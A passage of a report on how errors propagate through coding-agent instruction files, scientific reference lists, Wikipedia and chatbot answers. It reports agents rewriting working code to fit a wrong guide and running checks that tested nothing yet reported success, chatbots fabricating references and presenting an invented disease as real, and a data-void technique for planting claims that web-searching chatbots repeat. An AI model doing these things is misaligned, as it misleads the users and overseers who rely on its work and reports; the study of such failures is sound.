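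Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 references to files and folders in the guides of open-source projects. Their program could not find 5.3% of the paths. When they examined a sample of the missing paths by hand, only 42% were real mistakes, since others were placeholders or examples. The estimated error rate is therefore about 2.2%, compared with 3.5% for READMEs, the introductory documentation that projects write for people. Slightly more than half of the mistakes in guides were there from the start, including some references to files that appeared to be invented. The rest arose when the code changed.

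AI involvement made little visible difference. The program failed to find 4.9% of the paths in guides whose first commit had an agent's signature, compared with 5.5% in the others. Ghimire and Damian did not check by hand how many of the missing paths in each group were real mistakes, and agents may also have written many of the unsigned guides.

Guides were less reliable about which parts of a program may use which others. Of 184 such rules, 33 (18%) were already false when written. In one project, the guide banned a standard package from part of the code that already imported it 107 times. Most of these rules came from commits without an agent's signature, and several described changes that a team was still making, so they are weak evidence of AI mistakes. An agent that reads one still gets a false picture of the code.

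There is very little evidence on how often such mistakes spread between projects. Apart from invented package names, nobody seems to have traced an AI-written mistake from one project's documentation to another's. Ghimire and Damian found mistakes but did not look for copies of them, while Zhu and colleagues found similar skill files but did not check whether the instructions were correct.

### How agents respond to wrong instructions

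Coding agents often act on mistakes in their instruction files. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the code disagreed. For example, the file might call for status messages with `print` while all the existing code used a logging tool. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, each added a feature to every project, and they followed the instruction file in 90.1% of their choices.

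Claude Code reported the conflict between the guide and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the guide in most of its choices. Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict, and in 20 of 80 runs it rewrote existing code to match the guide's incorrect line. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive information. The agent's software gives the model the guide as instructions and the code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output, partly so that text hidden in a file or web page can't take control of an agent. To test this explanation, Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instructions telling the agent to follow the code when it disagreed with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped.

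That sentence works well when the guide is wrong and the code is right, which was true of every project in the experiment. If a correct guide required a safety check that the existing code lacked, the same sentence could lead the agent to leave it out. Sun and colleagues found experimentally that agents already tend to copy insecure code.

The 90.1% is a rough estimate of s, before any review, for an error passing from a guide into new code. It comes from projects designed to contain a conflict in every choice, so it doesn't measure how often real guides mislead agents. Later agents could copy the new code even after someone had corrected the guide.

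*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) found that real outdated instructions caused less damage. The study took one outdated line from each of three active projects and had two models fix bugs with the line unchanged, corrected or removed, in 732 runs altogether. One line gave a command for testing a program called pyflow, but the tests had moved to another folder in July 2026. Agents tried the old location in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated line, the agent's first check of its work ran no tests. The computer often reported such a check as successful because the agent had passed the output through a second command that did succeed.

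The agents nearly always recovered and fixed the bug. With the wrong test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about two extra steps per run, a third more than with the correct one. Mehtiyev and colleagues could not detect extra effort for the other model or for the other two instructions. One of those two gave an outdated location for some code, but the agents never went there because their tasks didn't require it.

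People could have made these mistakes too, and none of the experiments compared them with mistakes that AI had written. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compared AI-written guides with guides written by developers. Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with AI-written guides than with no guide, and slightly more with developers' guides. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the study did not establish whether factual mistakes contributed to the results. Both kinds of guide made the work more expensive.

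None of the agents that Mehtiyev and colleagues tested corrected the outdated line, even after working around it. Developers do better when they move the code themselves. Ghimire and Damian found that 61% of outdated paths were corrected or removed, mostly in the same commit that changed the code. The other 39% were still wrong when the study ended, typically about two months after the change.

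## Fabricated references in the scientific literature

Authors copied citations from other people's reference lists long before language models existed, and misprints show how common this was. The same reasoning can help determine whether fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist, also spread from paper to paper.

### What misprints reveal about copying

Simkin and Roychowdhury studied a physics paper and found 196 misprinted citations to it, but only 45 different misprints. They used the ratio to estimate how many citers had taken the citation details from the paper itself.

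In a simple version of the argument, a share q of citers type the entry from the original. The rest copy it from an earlier reference list, chosen at random, together with any misprint in it. Everybody also has the same small chance, e, of making a new slip. Once the share of misprinted citations, x, has levelled off, it satisfies

x = e + (1 − q)x

because a citation can be wrong through a new slip or through copying. This gives x = e/q, so new slips make up a share q of all misprinted citations. If nobody repeats another person's slip by chance, the number of new slips equals the number of different misprints, and

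q = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

By this estimate, 77% of citers copied the entry. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, rounds the remaining 23% to 20% and describes them as having read the paper. The misprints don't show this, since people can read a paper and still copy the entry to save typing. The estimate also depends heavily on one wrong page number that appeared 78 times. Without it, q would be 44/118, or 37%.

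That objection doesn't apply to fabricated references, because nobody can have read a work that doesn't exist. But identical fabricated references are not necessarily copies. They can also be separate errors with a common cause.

Citations can also make a weak claim look well supported even when all the cited papers are real. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped 242 papers that discussed the belief that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, injures the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Authors neglected papers that weakened or refuted the belief, and many who repeated it had no data of their own about it. Some cited a hypothesis as fact. Checking that each cited paper existed would not have revealed these problems.

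### How a fabricated reference gets into a paper

In early 2026, Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited his work. He didn't recognize the reference. Its title resembled that of a 2021 preprint (a paper posted online before peer review), but it named *Nature* as the journal, and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports a co-author's explanation that a language model had suggested the reference and that it had slipped in during drafting. The journal has since corrected the reference.

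Few fabricated or distorted references have such a clear source, but experiments show how easily models produce them. Naddaf and Quill describe one in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health and fabricated nearly 20% of the 176 references. One was a plausible review article credited to three real researchers who had published together. It named a real journal and gave a believable volume and page range. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of computer science papers, and between 14% and 95% of the references were invalid, depending on the model. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and authors can discard a bad suggestion, so the rates are weak evidence of how many fabricated references reach readers today.

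### The largest count

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for fabricated references in papers that people had actually posted or published. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 onwards. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical research. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, set out the procedure:

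1. They searched for each title in a combined index of two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and accepted nearly identical titles. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. They used a language model to discard references to non-academic sources, such as news articles, and to correct titles that their software had misread. After a second search, 1.54% of references remained unmatched.
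3. They looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. They accepted a title if Google Scholar had the work itself, or if at least three records mentioned or cited it.

A reference that fails all three steps may still be genuine, for example if the work is in an obscure journal or is cited under a translated title. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as the ordinary error rate. They counted only the rise above it, after adjusting for changes in which journals authors cite. The method therefore estimates the total number of fabricated references but does not identify individual ones.

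| Collection | Estimated fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimate 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections for the whole of 2025. Their data end in August, so they projected the last four months from an exponential curve. PubMed Central contributes 64% of the August total, and its count must be scaled up from the 10% sample that they checked. Neither step looks unreasonable, since twelve months at the August level would give about 153,000, but the total is less certain than its precision implies.

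To check the method, eight students searched manually for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections, all from the third quarter of 2025, without using language models. In every collection, the share they judged not to exist agreed with the statistical estimate within the margin of error.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

The researchers could establish that a cited work did not exist, but not who or what had invented it. The evidence that AI was responsible comes from when and where the references appeared. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, when models that could search the web and compile reference lists were coming into use. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields), and so did individual papers with more of those signs. AI is therefore the most likely cause of most of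 the rise, although other causes may have contributed. Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, also produce fabricated references, and may use language models to do so.

Most affected papers contain only a small proportion of fabricated references, so they are not obvious fakes. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% unmatched references rose by 3.6 percentage points, whereas the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. One would expect this pattern if authors asked a model for references, received mostly real ones and didn't check them all.

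Senior authors on affected papers also had fewer earlier publications than those on similar papers, from 27% fewer in PubMed Central to 73% fewer on SSRN. Papers by little-known authors probably attract fewer readers, which should limit copying by reducing m, the average number of reuses per flawed work, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

### Why another audit found so few

In May 2026, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues reported a far lower count in *The Lancet* after auditing PubMed Central. They found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 of about 2.5 million papers, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and reached 1 in 277 between January and mid-February 2026.

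The two audits can be compared for late 2025. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues checked have about 51 references each, so a fabricated share of 0.27% comes to

0.0027 × 51 × 10,000 ≈ 1,400 per 10,000 papers

Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, which is 27 times fewer. (The 1,400 may be somewhat too high, because Zhao and colleagues left out references without a title when they calculated the share. If such references were as common in PubMed Central as in the four collections together, the figure would be about 1,100.)

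Most of the gap probably comes from how Topaz and colleagues chose the references to check. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they retrieved the record for each reference's claimed identifier and compared it with the reference. They searched four databases for any reference that still looked suspicious after filtering, and called it fabricated if none of them contained it. This procedure works only for references with a PubMed identifier, the number of a record in the PubMed index, so they excluded the 23% without one.

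A work that doesn't exist has no identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only with an identifier belonging to another paper. A model may have invented the identifier, or software may have matched the reference to the wrong record. The audit therefore probably excluded most fabricated references.

Both results could be correct. Ten thousand papers in the *Lancet* audit have about 508,000 references, of which some 115,000 lack an identifier. If 1,350 of these (1.2%) were fabricated, that would account for the whole difference. The share would have to be higher if only academic references were counted, because the references without an identifier also include books and websites.

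The studies also define fabricated references differently. Zhao and colleagues compared only titles, so they could count a real paper as fabricated if a model had thoroughly rewritten its title. Topaz and colleagues counted real references with the wrong identifier separately. They estimated that 91% of the references they called fabricated really were, but Practical Neurology notes that they did not estimate how many they had missed.

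The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is the better guide to the total number of fabricated references. The *Lancet* audit provides better evidence about individual cases, such as a 2025 surgical paper in which 18 of 30 references did not exist. Both audits found that fabricated references rose steeply from mid-2024, even though they used different search methods.

### Other counts

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked the references in accepted papers from four computer science conferences. They ignored ordinary errors such as a wrong year and counted only references that cited nonexistent works or gave substantially wrong author lists. These usually made up fewer than 1% of references, but in 2025 about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and at USENIX Security had at least two likely fabricated references.

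Xu and colleagues found far fewer at some of the same conferences. Their software checked the titles of 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from 2020 to 2025 and flagged 2,530. Research assistants examined these by hand and judged 739 to be invalid. Only 68 papers from eight conferences over six years had more than one invalid reference. By comparison, one in twenty of the 5,287 NeurIPS papers that Xu and colleagues collected for 2025 would be about 260 papers.

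The results differ partly because a reference with a real title and invented authors counts as fabricated in only one of the studies. Xu and colleagues may also have missed many fabricated titles. They checked 400 of the references that their software had accepted and found no mistakes, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, or as many as 16,000 missed cases among 2.2 million references.

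Their results also show that invalid references are not always due to AI. Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had at least one invalid reference, including papers from before ChatGPT, compared with 1.61% in 2025. A 2022 security paper cited a 2021 conference paper called "Heimdallr", with no authors listed, that does not appear in the conference proceedings. A language model is unlikely to have produced that reference in 2022.

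Counts of affected papers also vary. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software, to examine more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. They checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 had at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the sample, compared with 0.2% of biomedical papers in the *Lancet* audit that year. A few hundred less suspicious publications remained unchecked. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers on computing education from 2025 and 2026. Most of the references that first looked suspicious were real but had mistakes or unusual details.

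### How many survive checking

Moderators, reviewers and editors all have a chance to stop a fabricated reference. arXiv's moderators often judge a submission's suitability from its title and abstract, and do not systematically check its references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected submissions. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in them were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, 78.8% of all fabricated references were in manuscripts that the moderators accepted. The moderators stopped the others mostly as a side effect of rejecting poor papers, so these figures do not show how well a deliberate check of references would work.

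Zhao and colleagues tested whether journals remove fabricated references by comparing 2,241 bioRxiv preprints, all containing unmatched references, with their published versions in PubMed Central. An estimated 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. The true share could be slightly higher, because the researchers matched references by title and would have counted one as removed if an editor had only changed its title.

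The 85.3% applies only to preprints that a journal later published. Of the 9,245 bioRxiv preprints with an unmatched reference, journals had published 3,992 (43%) by December 2025. The others may still have been under review, or journals may have rejected them, in some cases because of their references. The chance that a fabricated reference in a preprint reaches a journal is therefore lower than 85.3%.

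Journals may stop many fabricated references by rejecting whole manuscripts, but leave most of those in the manuscripts they accept. That would help to explain why Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published papers, a figure the company's chief executive gave to Naddaf and Quill. One journal editor said she had rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in a single month because of fake references. The tenfold difference comes from a company with a product to sell, and not every flagged reference is fabricated.

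Publishers rarely correct fabricated references after publication. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) states that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers that Topaz and colleagues identified, so nearly all of the fake references remained available for others to copy. The figure doesn't show that publishers refused to act, because many of the papers were only months old and the publishers may not have known about the references.

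### References that become search results

In a small survey by Xu and colleagues, 72.6% of respondents mainly prepared references with Google Scholar's "Cite" button, which produces a ready-made entry, and 4.8% copied entries from other papers. About four in ten admitted to pasting entries without checking them. If these habits are typical, a false record in a search engine can reach many more authors than a false entry in one paper's reference list.

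Google Scholar can create such records automatically. Tay, a librarian, explains that it extracts the reference lists from the papers it collects and tries to match each reference to a document it already has. If it finds no match, it may create a citation-only entry, a record based only on the reference. Google Scholar labels these entries "citation" and shows how many papers cite the supposed work, but there is usually no link to a full text.

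Many citation-only entries are for real works, such as print-only books and blog posts by Tay that academic papers have cited. A fabricated reference gets the same kind of entry, and a rising citation count can make it look more credible. Tay notes that library systems can also turn such a reference into what looks like a catalogue record, with an option to request a copy. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, by contrast, appear not to create records for references they can't match, but they may attach a fabricated reference to a real paper with a similar title.

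Zhao and colleagues found that, from 2024 onwards, citation-only entries became much more common among the references they checked in all four collections. They warn that fabricated references are becoming embedded in the databases that people use to check whether a work exists. The danger is real, but the rise does not show that authors are copying these references. Zhao and colleagues count a title as a citation-only entry regardless of how many papers mention it. If 1,000 authors each publish a different fabricated reference, the number of entries can rise by 1,000 without any copying.

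### The fabrications that the largest count leaves out

The procedure for the main estimate has the opposite problem. It accepts a title as real once at least three Google Scholar records mention or cite it. Zhao and colleagues chose this rule to avoid mistaking obscure but genuine works for fabrications, and to prevent a fabricated reference from passing as real merely because Google Scholar had indexed the one paper containing it.

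But the rule leaves the fabrications that have spread most out of the count. Suppose a model invents two titles. One stays in a single paper, and fifty more authors copy the other from the paper where it first appeared. If Google Scholar has indexed all these papers, the procedure counts the first title as unmatched and accepts the second as genuine in all 51 papers. The estimate of 146,932 therefore mostly covers fabrications that have spread little or not at all, and it can't show how many have spread widely.

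Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a threshold of two mentions and found a similar rise over time. A higher threshold would be more informative about copying. If they accepted only titles with at least ten mentions and again subtracted the pre-ChatGPT level, the increase in the estimate would show roughly how many fabricated references involved titles mentioned three to nine times. The subtraction would also remove from the estimate most of the genuine but obscure works that the stricter rule would wrongly reject.

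### The wrong title in sixteen papers

Looking for the same false title in several papers is a more direct way to study spread. Xu and colleagues list ten invalid titles that recurred at the conferences they examined. The most common, in 16 papers, was "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real paper, from 2020, is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Google Scholar lists 220 citations for the wrong title.

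Xu and colleagues found that the citation button on OpenReview, the website where the conference published the paper, returned the wrong title, so the mistake probably did not come from AI. If most of the 16 author teams used that button, they made a common-cause error, with the website, rather than a shared language model, as the cause. Some teams may also have copied the entry from one another, since the researchers traced one case in which later papers copied a faulty reference from an earlier one.

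The next most common title, which describes a result in game theory, appeared in seven papers. Another appeared in five, and the remaining seven appeared in two or three each. Together, the ten titles account for 48 of the 739 invalid references. If the first use of each title was the original mistake and every later use was a copy, 38 of the 739 (5%) were copied from other papers. The method used earlier for the misprints would then give a spread number of about 0.05, compared with 0.77 for the misprints.

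That figure is too low if authors copied these references in papers outside the eight conferences, as the 220 citations of the AugMix title suggest, or if the list leaves out other repeated titles. It is too high if the repeats came from a faulty button. It also counts human and AI mistakes together, and the only source that Xu and colleagues identify for a repeated title is a website. They reasonably conclude that researchers may be copying from papers that already contain errors, but their repeated titles are not evidence that AI-introduced errors spread this way.

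Xu and colleagues also describe a case in which it is hard to tell whether the cited work exists. A 2024 security paper cited a supposed 2018 article on using heat maps to detect tampered computer chips. Google Scholar listed the article only as a citation, and the volume and page numbers did not fit the journal. The same group of researchers had cited it repeatedly, so Xu and colleagues suspect it may be an internal document that outsiders can't see.

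### The reference with 43 citations

"Education Governance and Datafication" is the best-known fabricated reference shared by many papers. It is attributed to the education researchers Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, who have published together on related subjects but never wrote this work. When Tay examined its citation-only entry in Google Scholar in 2025, it had 43 citations.

Some of the papers that cite the reference are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed and when few authors could have used a language model to write references. If those dates are correct, a person rather than a language model probably created the reference, perhaps by confusing two of the pair's real publications, and AI may later have helped to spread the error. Tay suspects that at least some of the early citations are human mistakes. However, the papers came from very poor-quality sources, and Tay doubts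 their dates. A copy of one of these papers in a web archive from before late 2022 would largely settle the matter.

How the reference reached 43 citations is just as uncertain. Authors may have copied it from other papers or found it in Google Scholar. A language model with web search may have found a page that cited the reference and treated that citation as proof that the paper existed. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about the reference in 2025, it answered that the paper was real and pointed to a page that cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the reference as fake after finding a social media post about it.

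Or several models may have produced the same reference, or close variants of it, without any copying. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models* summarizes a study of this reference that concludes such fabrications are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. If so, a model asked for sources on data in education policy might well suggest the same two authors and a very similar title to many users. Google Scholar could then combine the variants into one entry and add up their citations as though they referred to a single work.

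Differences between the 43 citations could help distinguish between these explanations. Copied entries should share arbitrary details, such as a wrong page range, and appear only after the source was available. References that models produced independently should agree on predictable parts, such as the authors and general subject, but vary more in the journal, year and pages. Simkin and Roychowdhury used similar reasoning, but the inference is weaker here because the same model can also repeat an arbitrary detail.

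### Entry, persistence and copying

The amount of evidence varies widely between the three stages. Fabricated references have certainly entered the literature in large numbers since 2024, probably more than 100,000 in 2025 alone. Several independent counts found an increase, though they disagree about its size, and AI is very likely the main cause.

There is also good evidence that these references persist, though for a narrower group of papers. Most fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints remained when a journal published the paper, but nobody has measured what share of all fabricated references survive from first draft to publication. Journals could be stopping many of them by rejecting the manuscripts.

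Almost no one has measured whether authors copy AI-fabricated references from one paper into another. The lead author of the *Lancet* audit, Maxim Topaz, said in Columbia Nursing's announcement that other papers were already citing some of the fabricated references and that some appeared in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments. The announcement gives no numbers. Authors very probably do copy fabricated references, since they copied misprints in the same way and many still paste references without checking them, but the spread number could be close to zero or close to that of the misprints.

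The *Lancet* audit could be a starting point for measuring how often fabricated references are copied from paper to paper, because it identified individual references. Researchers could find the earliest paper that cites each fabricated title, then search for the title in later papers by other authors. They would also need to ask the language models available at the time for references on the same subject, many times over. If the models readily produced a title again, its later appearances could be common-cause errors, in which models generated the same title separately for different papers. A title that the models almost never repeated, but that kept appearing in later papers with the same arbitrary details, would be much stronger evidence of copying.

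## False statements in encyclopedias, search answers and court rulings

A false statement in an encyclopedia can acquire a real source if an outside author repeats it in print and an editor then cites that author as evidence. This differs from a fabricated reference, which still refers to a work that doesn't exist, however many authors copy it.

### Circular sourcing

The loop has four steps:

1. An editor adds a statement to an encyclopedia article without a source.
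2. A journalist or author looks up the subject and repeats the statement, usually without saying where it came from.
3. Another editor notices that the statement has no source, finds the newspaper article or book, and cites it.
4. Later readers see a statement with a respectable source, and some of them repeat it.

An error can seem to have independent support without anyone acting dishonestly. In the invented `uploads` example, the security handbook recommends the faulty path check because the package's documentation does. If the maintainer cited the handbook to reassure a worried user, they would only be repeating the documentation's advice.

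One well-documented case from before language models involves the Casio F-91W, a wristwatch released in 1989. In 2009, someone put the year 1991 into its Wikipedia article, and the BBC repeated the wrong year in 2011. People who checked with primary sources repeatedly confirmed the 1989 date, but the error was hard to remove because the BBC normally counts as a reliable source. Editors restored the correct year only after KSNV, an American television station, covered the mistake in 2019, which gave them a published article to cite.

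A claim deleted from an encyclopedia can return with a citation to a source newer than the claim itself. In 2007, an encyclopedia editor wrote in an article that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". The claim disappeared from the article in 2010 and returned in 2015 with a source dated 2011. In 2023, the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit. By then, it was appearing in books.

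A little probability shows why an outside source is so persuasive and why it can be worthless. Suppose an editor thinks a statement is as likely to be true as false, and that a newspaper doing its own research prints true statements of this kind four times as often as false ones. The odds after seeing it in the newspaper are

odds = 1 × P(printed if true) / P(printed if false) = 1 × 4 = 4

which is a probability of 80%. A second independent newspaper would raise the odds to 16, or 94%. But a newspaper that copied the encyclopedia would have printed the statement either way. The ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 50% no matter how many such newspapers the editor finds. (The numbers are invented.)

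A language model could write the unsupported sentence, write the outside article that repeats it, or suggest that article to an editor looking for a source. None of the cases below is a complete loop that started with an AI-written sentence in an encyclopedia, but several show parts of one.

### AI-written text in Wikipedia

In October 2024, researchers at Princeton University reported that about 5% of 3,000 articles added to English Wikipedia that August had been created with AI. Some of these covered harmless subjects, and AI had probably only helped with their wording. Others promoted businesses or political interests. The 5% figure doesn't measure errors, and it excludes AI text that editors added to existing articles. It also predates Wikipedia's current rules.

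Volunteers found the mistakes by reading the articles. An editor who tried an early version of ChatGPT thought its overview of one topic was decent but found that its citations were fabricated. By 2024, a volunteer group called AI Cleanup was deleting whole articles about things that did not exist.

Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, has spot-checked their work since ChatGPT came out, at first mainly to make sure the citations were real, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. In January 2026, it warned that AI-generated text often failed verification, meaning the cited source did not support the sentence. This is harder to notice than a fabricated reference because the link works and the title is right, so someone has to read the source to find the mistake.

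Translation can introduce errors even when the original article is correct. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, pays translators a monthly stipend and has language models do most of the work. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors noticed errors added by some of these translations, including a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of France. A reviewer can find such errors only by reading both languages or checking the sources, and most readers of the English article will do neither.

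### Machine translation in small languages

English Wikipedia has many volunteers who can look for these errors, but some other editions have almost none. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, and only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to its edition in two decades. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) describes how Kenneth Wehr, who grew up in Germany, took over the edition in about 2021 and began by deleting almost everything in it.

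The only active administrator of the Greenlandic Wikipedia had to keep finding and deleting new machine-generated text, which was often nonsense. It came at first from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate. A review eventually concluded that the edition should close and that any remaining content should move to the Incubator, a site where volunteers develop new language editions. AI was only one of the reasons. The edition had never had a working community of editors, and people in Greenland seemed to have a negative view of it.

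The Greenlandic Wikipedia is an extreme case of a common problem. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a language related to Greenlandic and spoken in Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

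These estimates cover how much text came from machines, not how many statements are wrong. They suggest that s, the share of reuses in which an error passes unnoticed, can be close to one, because an error can't be caught if nobody who reads the language reviews the page. Wikipedia is sometimes the largest online source of text in such a language, so developers can also end up training translation systems on the errors.

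### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

On 20 March 2026, editors of English Wikipedia adopted a stricter rule on AI-generated text. The earlier rule had banned only generating new articles from scratch. Administrators had been receiving more and more reports about AI text, and editors "were being overwhelmed", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. More than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it, Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

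Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content" in new or existing articles. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing, if a person reviews the changes and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, subject to a separate guideline. Wikipedia's page on large language models calls the guideline "a near-blanket ban".

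Both exceptions could still allow some errors. According to the guideline, a model asked for a copyedit may change the meaning of a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it. Wiki Education repeatedly found this fault. The second exception permits the kind of work in which the Open Knowledge Association's errors arose. The guideline applies only to the English edition, although the small editions have far fewer people to correct mistakes.

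Since August 2025, editors have been able to nominate suspected AI-generated articles for speedy deletion. An ordinary nomination can leave an article online for a week while editors discuss it, giving others time to copy from it. An automatic filter has checked for possible AI text since December 2025, and since September 2026 it has also checked for citations that may have come from a chatbot. Another tool, which reached all language editions in October 2026, warns people who paste text containing a chatbot's metadata. Like the searches for AI signatures in code, these tools look for traces of AI use, so an editor can avoid the paste warning by retyping a false sentence.

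### AI-written encyclopedias and gaps in search results

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia run by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, opened in October 2025. Unlike Wikipedia, it uses the language model Grok to generate some of its entries, and visitors can suggest corrections but cannot edit an entry directly. Other entries are copies of Wikipedia articles, some altered and some nearly word for word.

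A chatbot that searches the web can use a Grokipedia entry as it would any other page. If it finds the same statement there and in Wikipedia, Grokipedia may have copied it from Wikipedia, in which case the second page adds no evidence. As with copied code, a mistake that editors have removed from Wikipedia can remain in an older copy.

On most subjects, a false page competes with many correct ones, but it has no competition on a subject that nobody else has written about, which researchers call a data void. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes two ways to create one deliberately. An attacker can attach an invented claim to a real event, for example that small aircraft are always red at the 2026 Singapore Airshow. People who hear the rumor and ask a chatbot about it will use a combination of words that appears only on the attacker's page. The attacker can also invent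 a term and define it, so that every search for the term leads to that definition. The researchers used only harmless subjects and discarded a made-up medical regimen in case someone came across it outside the study.

AI systems can create the same kind of gap by accident. When a model invented the package name `react-codeshift`, the first files to mention it were the ones that contained the mistake, so anyone who searched for the name would have found only files that seemed to confirm that the package existed.

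### The invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how information from the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. In early 2024, she and her team invented bixonimania, an eyelid discoloration supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They published two blog posts on Medium and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The first blog post appeared in March and the preprints in late April and early May.

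They made the deception easy to detect. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes its subjects as "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". An expert would have seen other signs. Dermatologists classify skin on a scale from type I to type VI, but the preprint reports on types Q and Z. Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometers, which run from green to red. The reference list includes a 2023 article on managing bixonimania, although nobody had named the disease until 2024.

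Most of the jokes are in the body of the preprint. The abstract contains the impossible skin types and wavelengths but otherwise reads like that of an ordinary trial, with 50 participants and statistically significant results. Someone who read only the abstract could have missed the deception.

Chatbots began describing the disease as real almost at once. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted it. Some of the questions named the disease, while others asked about eyelid discoloration from blue light. Osmanovic Thunström said that a chatbot given only the symptoms first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and reached bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light.

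She presents the experiment mainly as a lesson about training data, which developers gather from the web. But the dates suggest that at least some of the early answers came from web search. The April answers appeared only weeks after the first blog post, and companies usually need much longer to train and release a model. A chatbot with web search can read a new page as soon as the search engine lists it. Chatbots that searched for bixonimania also encountered a data void, because every page about it came from the people who had invented it.

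### From a preprint to a journal and back

At least one published paper cited the invented disease, bixonimania. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* in November 2024, examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence in the discussion describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light and cites a source. The claim suited the paper's argument, because patients with severe dark circles reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 for those with mild ones.

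It is not known how the sentence got there. The authors may have read only the abstract, copied the reference from somewhere else or taken it from a chatbot. An AI system would have helped put the false statement in the journal only in the last case.

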